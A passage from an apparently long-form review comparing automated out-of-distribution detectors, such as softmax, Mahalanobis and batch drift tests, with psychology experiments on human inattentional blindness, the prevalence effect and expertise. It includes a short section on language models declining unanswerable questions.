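No detector was best on every benchmark. ASH had the highest scores in the table on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour method did well on CIFAR-10 but scored below the softmax baseline on near OOD for ImageNet. The best method on a public benchmark may therefore not be the best on an engineer's own dataset.

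Changing how the classifier was trained sometimes helped more than changing the scoring method. AugMix, which was not designed for OOD detection, trains a classifier on mixtures of randomly altered versions of each image. It raised ASH's near-OOD score from 78.2% to 82.2%, a larger gain than replacing the softmax baseline with ASH.

Outlier exposure scored 94.8% on the near-OOD tests for CIFAR-10, compared with 88.0% for the softmax baseline. Its training outliers and the test outliers belonged to different categories, but the training outliers came from ImageNet, as did one of the two near-OOD test sets. The result may therefore overstate how well the method would handle novel inputs from an unrelated source.

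Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version, called *full-spectrum* detection, in which the ordinary test set includes corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes. A detector must accept a blurry or cartoon dog but flag an animal from an unknown class. They report that this seriously challenged every method. Detectors that do well on standard benchmarks may be responding partly to unfamiliar appearance, which is an error under the OpenOOD definition.

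Vision-language models such as CLIP turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared, so a detector built on one can check a picture against the names of the known classes and flag it if none fits. Engineers can also add names of things outside the classifier's list and flag any picture that fits one of those better than any known class. This is similar to outlier exposure, with words in place of sample pictures, and it has a similar weakness. Adding "psoriasis" may help a mole classifier reject psoriasis, but engineers can't add the name of a disease they haven't thought of. High benchmark scores for these detectors are also hard to interpret because the pretraining data probably overlaps with public test images.

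### Easy and hard cases in narrow fields

Medical and agricultural systems often handle one kind of image, so an irrelevant picture should be easy to detect. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by researchers at the medical software company VUNO, tested filters that separate standard colour photographs of the retina from other images, including brain scans, chest X-rays and other types of retinal image. Across 61,143 images, a neural network and a much simpler model both had an AUROC of 100%. The simpler model used 39 hand-designed measurements and relied heavily on whether the image contained a circle and had dark corners. It took as little as 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

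The test conditions were favourable because the researchers trained both models on tens of thousands of labelled images, most of them examples of what to reject. They describe a second group of images as external, but its skin photographs and bowel-endoscopy images come from sources that are also listed for training. The test shows that a filter can be nearly perfect when its designers can list the wrong inputs they expect, but it gives little information about how a filter handles kinds of images they did not list.

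*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* shows that a detector without such examples can fail to flag even plainly irrelevant images. Its author trained a network to sort apple leaves into five classes (healthy and four diseases), then showed it images of cars, textures and flowers. The network classified leaves with a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. The table gives AUROC in per cent for detecting each kind of outlier.

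| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy score, no retraining | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy score, trained on sample outliers | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra "unknown" class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The softmax detector was slightly worse than chance on cars and clearly worse than chance on flowers, so it tended to rate flowers as more familiar than apple leaves. The network had learned to distinguish leaf diseases, a task that did not require it to assign low confidence to images of cars. Switching to the energy score made almost no difference.

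Training on sample outliers made a large difference, although the samples were only 1,600 assorted images from ImageNet-O. The most direct method, adding an extra class for unknown images, was almost perfect. The author treats it as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it needs labelled outliers. But outlier exposure and the trained energy score used the same 1,600 images, so the extra-class method had no more data than they did.

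In the 2019 skin contest, by contrast, the top algorithm missed nearly all the untrained conditions, even though the winning team had trained on extra images. This is probably because scars and eczema look much more like the trained skin conditions than cars look like leaves. Training on sample outliers seems to work well for novelty that a person can easily see, but much less reliably for rare cases that resemble common ones.

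### Judging detectors on wrong predictions

All these scores are based on detecting novelty. Zhu and colleagues argue that a detector should instead reject the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and they tested nine detectors on that basis, using 45 classifiers and eight test sets. Four sets contained only new categories, three contained altered or newly collected images of known classes, and the last was ImageNet's ordinary validation set.

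Zhu and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would accept 99% of the correctly classified training images. They counted every accepted image that the classifier got wrong and every rejected image that it got right, and divided the total by the number of images. For the four sets of new categories, every accepted image counted as an error. They averaged this error rate over all eight sets, and also calculated a version with a 95% threshold.

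With the 99% threshold, maximum softmax probability had the lowest average error on three widely used classifiers, VGG19, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. On VGG19 its error was 31.8%, compared with 33.7% for ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing the energy score, and 68.3% for ViM, which combines features with logits. ViM did best on Swin-B, a transformer, but beat maximum softmax probability by only 0.14 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that researchers may have overestimated the field's progress over five years.

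The baseline's lead was small and depended on the threshold. With the 95% threshold on VGG19, ReAct had an error of 21.2% and the energy score 21.3%, slightly below the baseline's 21.8%. The evidence suggests that newer methods bring little consistent benefit for rejecting errors. It does not show that the baseline is good, since an average error near 32% leaves many wrong predictions undetected.

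The method of setting thresholds also matters. On VGG19, the Mahalanobis detector accepted more than 98% of the images in each of the four sets of new categories. Networks often respond differently to training images than to new ones, so a threshold based on training images can be badly placed even if the detector ranks inputs sensibly. AUROC would not reflect this problem because it does not depend on a threshold, but the problem would still affect a hospital or factory that sets its threshold from training data.

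Performance also varied with the classifier. On one set of new categories, ViM accepted 81% of the images with VGG19 but only 14% with another classifier. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that developers should present a detector and a classifier as a single system and not claim that a detector works with any network.

### When an unfamiliar colour is harder to detect

Anthony and colleagues found that detectors were often better at detecting a local artefact when it resembled the object that the classifier had learned to examine. These cases are exceptions to the natural assumption that inputs become easier to detect the less they resemble the training data. The researchers named this the *Invisible Gorilla Effect*, after the experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. They chose the name because people are also more likely to notice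 unexpected things that resemble what they are watching.

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, using three network designs. They trained each classifier up to 25 times from different random starting points. The images came from public collections of skin lesions, chest X-rays and factory products. The team labelled the colour of artefacts in 11,355 of these images.

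In their main skin experiment, Anthony and colleagues used classifiers that separated malignant from benign lesions, which were reddish brown on average. They tested whether detectors could find images containing ink or a colour chart, both absent from the training images. They report that the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, but do not say whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. The AUROC was 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for green, purple and black ink together.

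Only 22 images had red ink and no other colour, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 77% measured on 22 novel images has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Anthony and colleagues report a very small p-value for the difference between red and green ink, but it comes from 25 training runs tested on the same images. It therefore shows that the difference persists when the network is retrained, but not whether it would persist with a new set of red marks.

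#### Tests of the explanation

The colour charts provide more images, with 947 small charts in colours close to the lesions and 1,186 in other colours. Red charts might differ from black ones in size, position or the clinic that used them, so Anthony and colleagues controlled for these differences by recolouring the charts while keeping their shape and texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion.

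Most methods still detected lesion-coloured charts better, so colour was at least part of the cause, but the size of the effect varied greatly. The Mahalanobis detector scored 96.1% on charts recoloured to match lesions and 93.8% on charts recoloured black, a much smaller gap than for ink. FeatureNorm, which measures the size of a network's features, scored 61.5% and 46.5%. The controls are good evidence that colour affects detection, but they do not confirm the large difference for ink, because the researchers did not recolour the ink.

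Anthony and colleagues tested chest X-ray classifiers trained to identify enlarged hearts, which appear bright. When they added small squares covering 1% of the image, the Mahalanobis detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones, with an average difference of 6.3% in AUROC. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. This time the detector found dark squares more easily, by 4.3%. The reversal is the clearest evidence that the effect depends on what the classifier has learned to use in the image, not on a general advantage of bright marks.

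The factory images add less evidence. The metal-nut test had only eight images with black ink and eight with blue, and the two inks were almost equally far from the metal in colour. The paper also labels blue as the more similar colour in one table and black in another.

#### Why distance can mislead

According to Anthony and colleagues, the effect occurs because the Mahalanobis detector and some others give low weight to features that vary widely in the training set. If lesions vary greatly in brightness and colour, black ink may change mainly those features. The detector then gives the change little weight, even though the ink is unlike anything in the training images.

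To check this, they split the network's features into independent directions. For each direction, they measured how much the training images varied along it and how well it separated artefacts in lesion-like colours from those in other colours. Directions with more variation tended to carry more information about artefact colour, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.47), which leaves room for other causes.

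The results across methods fit this explanation. When an artefact's colour differed from the lesions', AUROC across the real ink and chart images fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods that use internal features and 1.5 points for methods based mainly on the classifier's output. The smaller fall did not always mean better detection. Maximum softmax probability scored 68.7% on the green, purple and black inks, slightly better than Mahalanobis, but only 57.5% on lesion-coloured charts, where Mahalanobis scored 96.7%.

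One method's performance did not fall in any of the three skin tests. It reconstructs each image with a diffusion model, a type of generative model, and measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the reconstruction and the original. It took nearly five seconds per image, while the Mahalanobis method took about 12 milliseconds.

#### Attempted remedies

Anthony and colleagues randomly varied the colours of the training images so that the classifier would rely less on colour. With strong variation, the Mahalanobis detector improved by more than 10 points on both red and other inks, so the gap between them remained. But several output-based methods became much worse at detecting red ink, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.5 points.

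They also removed the five feature directions that best distinguished artefact colours before computing the score. The table gives AUROC in per cent for ink.

| Detector | Red ink, before | Red ink, after | Other inks, before | Other inks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 75.8 |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1 | 75.3 | 52.9 | 74.5 |
| XOOD-M | 80.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 | 61.0 |

For the first two detectors, this nearly closed the gap without making red ink harder to detect, which supports the explanation based on variation. XOOD-M, another feature-based method, became worse at detecting both red and the other inks. Removing too many directions also worsened detection. With ten removed, the Mahalanobis scores fell to 53.7% for red and 59.4% for the other inks.

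The correction needs example artefacts. Anthony and colleagues chose the five directions using colour charts and then tested them on ink, so the correction transferred to a different object, but it still relied on knowing that colour was the problem. Engineers could photograph examples of an artefact they expect, such as ink, but they have no obvious way to choose the directions when they don't know what will appear.

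With some network layers, the Mahalanobis detector found red ink no more easily than black or purple. The researchers reported the configuration that worked best for each type of artefact. This is fair to every method, but in practice an engineer has to choose one configuration before seeing the artefacts, and would probably get lower scores.

The team excluded foundation models, so it did not test whether detectors built on CLIP share the weakness. Broad pretraining might give a model separate features for ink, or the model might still discount differences in colour.

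### Detecting drift across a batch

Population drift needs a different test, because the change may not be detectable in any single case. Suppose a clinic's patients averaged 50 years old in the training data, with a standard deviation of 15, and now average 53. A detector that scores each patient by age would have an AUROC of only 56%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 7% of the new patients.

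The average age of a batch is much more informative, because random variation in an average shrinks as the batch grows. If δ is the change in standard deviations, here 0.2, and n is the number of patients, a one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 5% detects the change with probability

Φ(δ√n − 1.645).

| Patients in the batch | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16% |
| 50 | 41% |
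| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 88% |
| 400 | 99% |

This calculation assumes that somebody already knows to monitor age. A system that monitors 1,000 measurements must make each test much stricter to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If only age had changed, the chance of detecting the change with 200 patients would fall from 88% to about 14%. The problem is worse for images, which contain many thousands of pixel values.

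Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to reduce images to fewer numbers before testing whether a batch differs from ordinary images. They altered sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, for example by adding noise or removing some examples of one class, and tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images. The best general approach used the softmax class probabilities of an already trained classifier. It compared the distribution of each probability between the new batch and a batch of ordinary images, and corrected for the number of comparisons. These probabilities can be poor at revealing a single novel image, but small changes in them become detectable when they shift in the same direction across many images.

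A batch test can also flag a harmless change. If a clinic's patients are older but the classifier is equally accurate for them, the test is right that the patients have changed, but the clinic may not need to act. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduces the Detectron, a test designed to focus on changes that could make the classifier unreliable.

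The Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the original one on the training data but disagree with it on the new batch. If the batch is ordinary, these aims conflict, because the new inputs resemble training inputs on which the classifiers must agree. If the classifiers can disagree much more than they would on an ordinary batch of the same size, the training data does not determine the right answers for the new batch. The test can work on batches of a few dozen cases, fewer than many earlier tests need, but it requires training new models for each batch.

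Batch tests do not identify which cases are responsible, and they cannot give a warning until enough cases have arrived. A clinic that sees ten patients a week would need 20 weeks to collect the 200 in the example above. Weekly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Batch tests can therefore supplement detectors that check each input, but cannot replace them.

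### Language models and unanswerable questions

A large language model can express doubt in words, which might make a separate detector unnecessary. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. Some questions have no known answer or leave out necessary information. Others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or require information more recent than the model's training data.

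In a test of 20 language models, larger ones were not much better at declining to answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced this ability by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually improves answers. One plausible cause is that this training mostly rewards reaching a final answer. A carefully written instruction to decline when appropriate helped but did not solve the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to systems released in 2026.

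Recognising an unanswerable question differs from detecting an out-of-distribution input. Nobody can know the answer to "What will the price of copper be on this day in 2060?", but its wording is familiar and the training data probably includes many similar questions, so a detector that scores how common the text is would classify it as ordinary. Conversely, a new logic puzzle may be unlike anything in the training data and still have an answer that the model can work out.

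The two tasks overlap when a question concerns something absent from the training data, such as a recent event or an obscure person. Even then, a model has to detect that it lacks the fact, which is closer to error recognition than to novelty recognition. False premises are more like contextual anomalies. If a model is asked to describe the dog in a photograph with no dog, the question and the photograph are both ordinary, and the problem is apparent only when they are compared.

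A model that refused every question would be right about all the unanswerable ones but useless, so tests need to include answerable questions and count unnecessary refusals, just as OOD benchmarks count false alarms. A model's refusals may also not reflect its internal uncertainty. It may have a usable signal that its answer is doubtful but still answer because its training encouraged it to respond.

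## Experiments on people noticing the unexpected

Psychologists often get only one useful observation from each participant, because a person who has seen one surprise starts to look for the next. Researchers can test a detector on thousands of unfamiliar images without this effect. Much of the psychological research concerns *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected thing while attending to another task.

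### One surprise per person

The Invisible Gorilla Effect is named after an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), in which about half of the people counting basketball passes did not notice a person in a gorilla suit. Mack and Rock (1998), who coined the term "inattentional blindness", used a simpler method. Their volunteers judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and after several rounds another shape appeared with the cross. In such tests, 25% to 75% of people usually miss the extra shape.

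*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sets out a strict test for inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, so only the first one a participant notices can count. The participant must be able to do the main task without detecting the object. Researchers must also measure noticing directly, by asking participants or recording an action that clearly reveals it.

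Someone who knows that odd things may appear will keep some attention free for them. Psychologists call this *divided attention*, and it may depend on different mental processes from noticing something without warning. This matters when comparing people with detectors, because hospital staff who are asked to report anything unusual have already been warned. Strict experiments measure how often people miss things they had no reason to look for, and people may perform differently when watching for oddities is part of their job.

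When people fail to report an unexpected object, they are unlikely to have seen it and forgotten it before being asked. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* (Wulff and Thomas, 2021) describes an experiment that supports this. Becklen and Cervone showed people a basketball video in which a woman with an umbrella walks across the screen, and for some viewers they stopped it while she was still visible. If forgetting were the cause, these viewers should have reported her most often, but only 7% did, compared with 34% of those whose video continued until she had left the screen.

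### Gorillas and tumours in medical scans

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked directly at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too. Because only 24 radiologists took part, the true miss rate for radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%.

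Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) repeated the gorilla experiment in *The invisible breast cancer* using abnormalities that matter to patients, because radiologists have no professional reason to look for gorillas. Fifty radiologists, half of them still in training, marked lung nodules in a practice scan and six further scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. Questioning afterwards showed that 33 of the 50 had not noticed the mass and 15 had not noticed the lymph nodes.

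To check that the abnormalities were visible, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and asked them which listed conditions it contained. One missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes. This second group had a strong hint, because "a breast mass" was on the list, and they worked online with two scans instead of seven. Even so, the large difference between the groups suggests that most of the first group missed the mass because they were looking for something else.

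Radiologists also miss breast cancers in ordinary practice. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* covers 84 patients who had a chest scan 3 to 18 months before their breast cancer diagnosis, when they had no known breast lesion. Radiologists missed the cancer on 54 of the scans (64%). Many of these cancers were probably much smaller than 9 cm, so the similarity to the experiment's 66% may be a coincidence.

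De Cassai, Negro and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger study of anaesthetists, *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology*. They posted five simulated patients in Facebook groups and asked respondents how they would manage each one. The fifth patient's chest X-ray had a gorilla's face hidden in the heart's shadow. Only 34 of 699 respondents (4.9%) reported the face or called the heart's shadow abnormal. In a visibility check, all twenty trainees could see the face, even on a small phone.

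That figure probably overstates how often anaesthetists miss the unexpected at work. All five patients had the same normal X-ray, apart from the gorilla, so respondents had good reason to stop examining it. In a trial run, everyone finished the survey in less than five minutes, or under a minute per patient. De Cassai and colleagues relied on answers to the question "Any comment on Patient 5?", so a respondent who saw the gorilla but did not mention it was counted as having missed it. They acknowledge that they could not tell how seriously people took the survey.

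### Why much of the medical evidence is weaker than claimed

Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine, including those by Drew, Williams and De Cassai and their co-workers. They found at least one problem with every study. They accept that surgeons, radiologists and nurses miss important things while concentrating on a task, but they doubt that inattentional blindness is always the reason.

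The most common problem was the use of several "unexpected" objects. In one study, chiropractic students viewed 20 X-rays, three of which contained gorillas. Anyone who spotted the first gorilla could then watch for the others, but the researchers did not report results for the first one separately. The last item on the students' questionnaire asked whether they knew of Drew's gorilla study. In another study, 142 people watched a video of a simulated resuscitation, and 76% did not notice that the patient's oxygen supply had become disconnected. Other odd changes came earlier in the video, so some viewers may already have been alert.

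Some studies made the object part of the task. Anaesthetists who watched a video of an operation had to report any abnormality, so they should have been looking for problems such as a leaking catheter. In another study, surgeons counted how often a colleague used an instrument and then had to say how many swabs remained in the wound. Swabs are common in surgery, and a surgeon who gave the wrong number may still have seen them.

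Other studies measured noticing poorly. One used nursing students' eye movements to judge whether they had noticed a simulated patient's worsening vital signs, even though people can look straight at something without noticing it. Many did not state which answers counted as noticing. That choice can matter. In the study by Williams and colleagues, three of the 17 radiologists who said they had seen signs of breast cancer had just answered "no" to at least one of two broader questions, about whether the scan seemed different and whether it contained other medical findings. They may have said "yes" to the specific question because it suggested the answer.

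While some of these flaws exaggerate how often people miss the unexpected, showing several unexpected objects at once may make people seem more observant than they would be with only one. Suppose half of all participants would notice a screw left in a patient and half would notice a wire. If both are present and noticing one does not affect noticing the other, 75% will notice at least one.

A more basic problem is that most experiments measure only hits, meaning how often people report an unexpected object that was there. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) describes a large set of experiments that also counted false alarms, using trials with no unexpected object. People tended to answer "no" when unsure. As a group, those who denied noticing anything could still report the object's location, colour and shape better than chance, so they had taken in some information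 about it, even if many individuals were unaware of doing so.

The gorilla experiments are hard to compare with detector benchmarks because nobody measured the false-alarm rate. A low hit rate may reflect a very strict threshold as well as poor sensitivity. Drew's radiologists had a hit rate of 17%. If the group can be treated as a single observer, and 1% of them would have reported a gorilla in a scan without one, the formulas for d′ and AUROC give 1.4 and 83%. At 5%, the AUROC falls to 68%.

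### What makes people more likely to notice

People notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are attending to and differs from what they are ignoring. Most, Simons and colleagues (2001) had volunteers follow black shapes moving around a screen and ignore white ones, or the reverse. Those following black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, while those following white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. About 30% of people in such experiments missed a bright red cross among black and white shapes, so even an object that stands out can go unnoticed. Anthony and colleagues' Invisible Gorilla Effect is a similar effect in automated out-of-distribution detectors.

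Hults and colleagues suggest that a radiologist looking for light spots may notice an unexpected light abnormality more readily than a dark one. Location may also matter. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the radiologists were looking for nodules inside the chest wall, and the breast mass lay outside it. This could explain why they missed the huge mass more often than swollen lymph nodes.

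People are usually less likely to notice something unexpected when their task is demanding. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons watched a video of an operation. Three of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed a stray swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% of each group noticed a stray suture in the centre, so counting affected only whether they noticed the object at the edge. Displays that overlay guidance on a surgeon's view can also reduce noticing.

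The effect of difficulty is not entirely consistent. *Alcohol increases inattentional blindness when cognitive resources are not consumed* reports an experiment in which 98 people watched a ball-passing video with three unexpected events. Those with a harder counting task missed an average of 2.55 events and those with an easier one missed 2.41, a difference small enough to be chance. But only six people noticed a player leave and only two noticed the curtain change colour, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of difficulty. The curtain result also shows that people can overlook a change in the general appearance of a scene, which is the human equivalent of missing some covariate shifts.

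Instructions strongly affect whether people notice something unexpected. Wulff and Thomas describe a study in which people watched a video of a busy shopping centre where somebody stole a shopping bag. Among those counting blue shirts, 81% missed the theft, compared with 62% of those counting shopping bags and 10% of those told simply to watch. Hults and colleagues cite a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who were asked to rule out melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object in the eye.

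Garg and colleagues (2022) measured how instruction affects the reading of real brain scans. In their prospective study of patients with a brain haemorrhage, 60 had a particular kind of additional lesion on their MRI scans. Neuroradiologists who read the scans in their routine work missed the lesions in 21 of these patients. Of two others whose only task was to look for such lesions, one found them in 59 patients (98%) and the other in 52 (87%).

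This result is consistent with a failure of attention, but it is not a strict test of inattentional blindness, since neuroradiologists know that such lesions occur. Routine readers also had to write a full report, which left them less time for any one finding. The remedy of telling readers what to look for does not work for novel cases, because nobody can tell them to look for a condition that nobody has thought of.

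A general warning helps people notice an unexpected object less than a specific warning does. Ward and Scholl showed people four unexpected objects in succession, questioned them each time and told them to watch for more. Even so, 13% could not report the fourth object when asked immediately.

### Mixed evidence on expertise

Experience might free attention by making the main task easier, or help people recognise what does not belong. But it might also teach them to ignore whatever has never been useful. Studies comparing experts with beginners support both views.

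Simons and Schlosser (2017) placed a gun in plain view on a car's dashboard during a simulated traffic stop, and experienced police officers noticed it more often than trainees. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, by contrast, experience monitoring security cameras gave no clear advantage. Wulff and Thomas report that half of the novices and 61% of the military personnel missed a woman who put down a suspicious package, looked into the camera and left. Medical students were much better than qualified anaesthetists at noticing a patient's head move in a surgical video that Hults and colleagues criticise.

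| Unexpected event | Experienced people who noticed | Less experienced people who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on a dashboard | 67% | 42% |
| Gorilla in a lung scan | 17% | 0% |
| Suspicious package on camera | 39% | 50% |
| Patient's head moving | 42% | 83% |

Differences in how relevant these events were to the experts do not fully explain the pattern. A suspicious package should matter to soldiers as much as a gun matters to police officers. The officers may have been checking for weapons, in which case the gun was not unexpected. Medical students may watch everything because they do not yet know which parts of an operation an anaesthetist can ignore.

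*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants. While attending to something else, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed an unexpected object. The odds of missing it were 1.33 times as high for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so experts could be somewhat worse or considerably better at noticing it. The object's relevance to the experts' field made no notable difference.

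Expertise can also make people worse at noticing the unexpected. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in fingerprints that participants had to match. Professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss the gorilla when it was large. Robson and Tangen regard this as a sign of skill, because analysts have learned to filter out information that does not help them compare prints. The same filtering would be harmful if the odd feature mattered.

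Within a profession, extra experience seems to make little difference. Williams and colleagues found moderate evidence that years of experience did not affect whether a radiologist saw the breast mass. Specialists in chest imaging were no more likely to notice it than other radiologists.

General mental ability is also a poor predictor of who will notice the unexpected. Simons, Hults and Ding (2024) combined 74 samples from 38 articles and found little connection between noticing and standard measures of attention, memory or reasoning. Employers therefore have no known test for choosing people who will spot the unexpected. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different goals or expectations, since one person may be looking for what would surprise another.

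Two people can help each other notice the unexpected even when they have the same expectations. In a campus study described by Wulff and Thomas, 49% of people walking alone without a phone missed a clown on a unicycle, compared with 29% of those walking in pairs. If each person in a pair independently had a 49% chance of missing the clown, and either would point it out to the other, both would miss it 24% of the time. The observed 29% is close to this, although people who walk in pairs may also differ from those who walk alone.

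### Rare targets and new versions of familiar ones

People also miss things they have been told to find, especially when those things are rare (the *prevalence effect*). Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

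Some of these misses may have been slips by people who had become used to pressing the "no" key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed the same corrections with more realistic pictures of baggage, but volunteers still missed many rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) found that extremely rare items in a smartphone game about baggage screening were especially easy to miss.

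The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known diagnoses to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancer, they missed 12%.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that rarity mainly changes people's threshold for answering "yes" and not their ability to tell targets from other things. Misses rise, but false alarms fall. This can be a sensible adjustment. If ordinary cases have scores with a mean of 0, targets have a mean of d′, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold that produces the fewest errors in total is

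d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′,

where p is the share of cases that are targets. The second term is zero when half of the cases are targets and grows as targets become rarer. The table compares the volunteers of 2005 with an imaginary observer who has a d′ of 2.5 and follows this rule.

| Share of pictures with a target | Targets missed by volunteers | Targets missed by the imaginary observer |
|---|---|---|
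| 50% | 7% | 11% |
| 10% | 16% | 36% |
| 1% | 30% | 72% |

The volunteers' threshold moved in the direction the rule requires, but apparently less far. The rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few people would accept when the target is a cancer or a bomb. Unlike the volunteers, a detector with a fixed threshold misses the same share of novel cases however rare they are.

Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from becoming stricter about what they reported as a target, and most failed. Brief practice with many targets and immediate feedback did work, and people kept a better threshold for a while afterward. This practice requires examples of the target, so it is more useful for rare but known threats than for unknown ones.

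Practice with known examples may not carry over to new ones. In *Specific-Token Effects in Screening Tasks* (2005), Smith, Redford and colleagues trained volunteers to find members of a target category in cluttered displays, again as a model of baggage screening. Performance improved while the same targets were repeated, then fell sharply when the researchers replaced them with new members of the category. The volunteers had apparently learned to recognise particular objects more than the category. The new targets were only mildly novel, because the volunteers knew what kind of thing to look for, so an unfamiliar type of weapon could be even harder to find.

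### Quick impressions that something is wrong

People can do much better when they attend to the whole image. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists could tell cancer patients from healthy women better than chance, even when they saw only the breast without the tumour. They must have been responding to something in the general texture of the tissue, not to a visible lump.

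An earlier study by Evans and colleagues (2013) shows that this skill comes from experience. Radiologists and specialists who examine cells under a microscope could detect abnormal images in their own field after a brief glimpse, but untrained people could not. The experts were poor at locating the abnormality. Their impressions resemble a detector's score, which can rank a whole image as suspicious without giving a reason.

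Williams and colleagues considered whether this rapid sense might protect radiologists from inattentional blindness, but most of their participants still missed a 9 cm tumour. The two results are compatible because Evans's participants knew they had to judge whether each image was abnormal, while Williams's participants were counting nodules. The glimpse experiments also tested breast cancer and other conditions that the experts had seen many times, so they are evidence that experts can quickly sense known kinds of abnormality, not novelty in general.

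Contextual anomalies offer a more direct comparison, because they are familiar things in the wrong place. Loftus and Mackworth (1978) found that people viewing a drawing of a farmyard looked at an octopus sooner than at an object that belonged there. Henderson, Weeks and Hollingworth (1999) did not find that people looked at misplaced objects sooner, but people did look at them for longer once they had found them. Ganis and Kutas (2003) recorded electrical activity in the brain and found a different response to objects that did not fit their scene, beginning about 0.3 seconds after the object appeared. People therefore register a mismatch quickly when they are attending to the object, but the mismatch may not attract their attention.

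Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested whether doctors notice contextual anomalies in text. They gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports and three minutes to read each one. Between two sentences about a patient's bones, one report contained either a line from the television series *Doctor Who* or a normal finding from an eye examination. Of the doctors given the quotation, 75% marked or mentioned it, compared with 22% of those given the eye finding. The two sentences were equally out of place, but the eye finding was in ordinary medical language, so a reader had to think about its meaning to see that it did not belong.

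The task was to describe any abnormalities in the reports, so it was not a strict test of inattentional blindness. Some doctors may also have noticed the sentence without mentioning it. The comparison is still useful because the doctors received one of the two versions at random. Of the 43 doctors who detected either sentence, only one proposed contacting the radiology department.

### Changes that appear only when someone acts

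The experiments so far tested whether participants noticed evidence that was in front of them. When a change is hidden, a person must first do something that reveals it. Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, studied this with a research version of Angry Birds, a video game in which players use a slingshot to fire birds at pigs sheltered by blocks of wood, ice and stone.

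Twenty volunteers first played ten ordinary levels as often as they liked, to learn how objects normally move. They then had one attempt at each of 15 levels in which some objects looked the same but behaved differently. In some levels the pigs fell more slowly, in others wooden blocks were four times as bouncy, and in the rest stone blocks could survive five times as much damage. The players had to report whether anything was different and describe what they saw.

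Pinto and colleagues calculated in advance how hard each change would be to detect. They assumed a perfect observer, who would recognise any abnormal movement, and asked how easily that observer's shots would produce one. If a player can hit N objects and n of those hits would reveal the change, the share of uninformative targets is

(N − n)/N.

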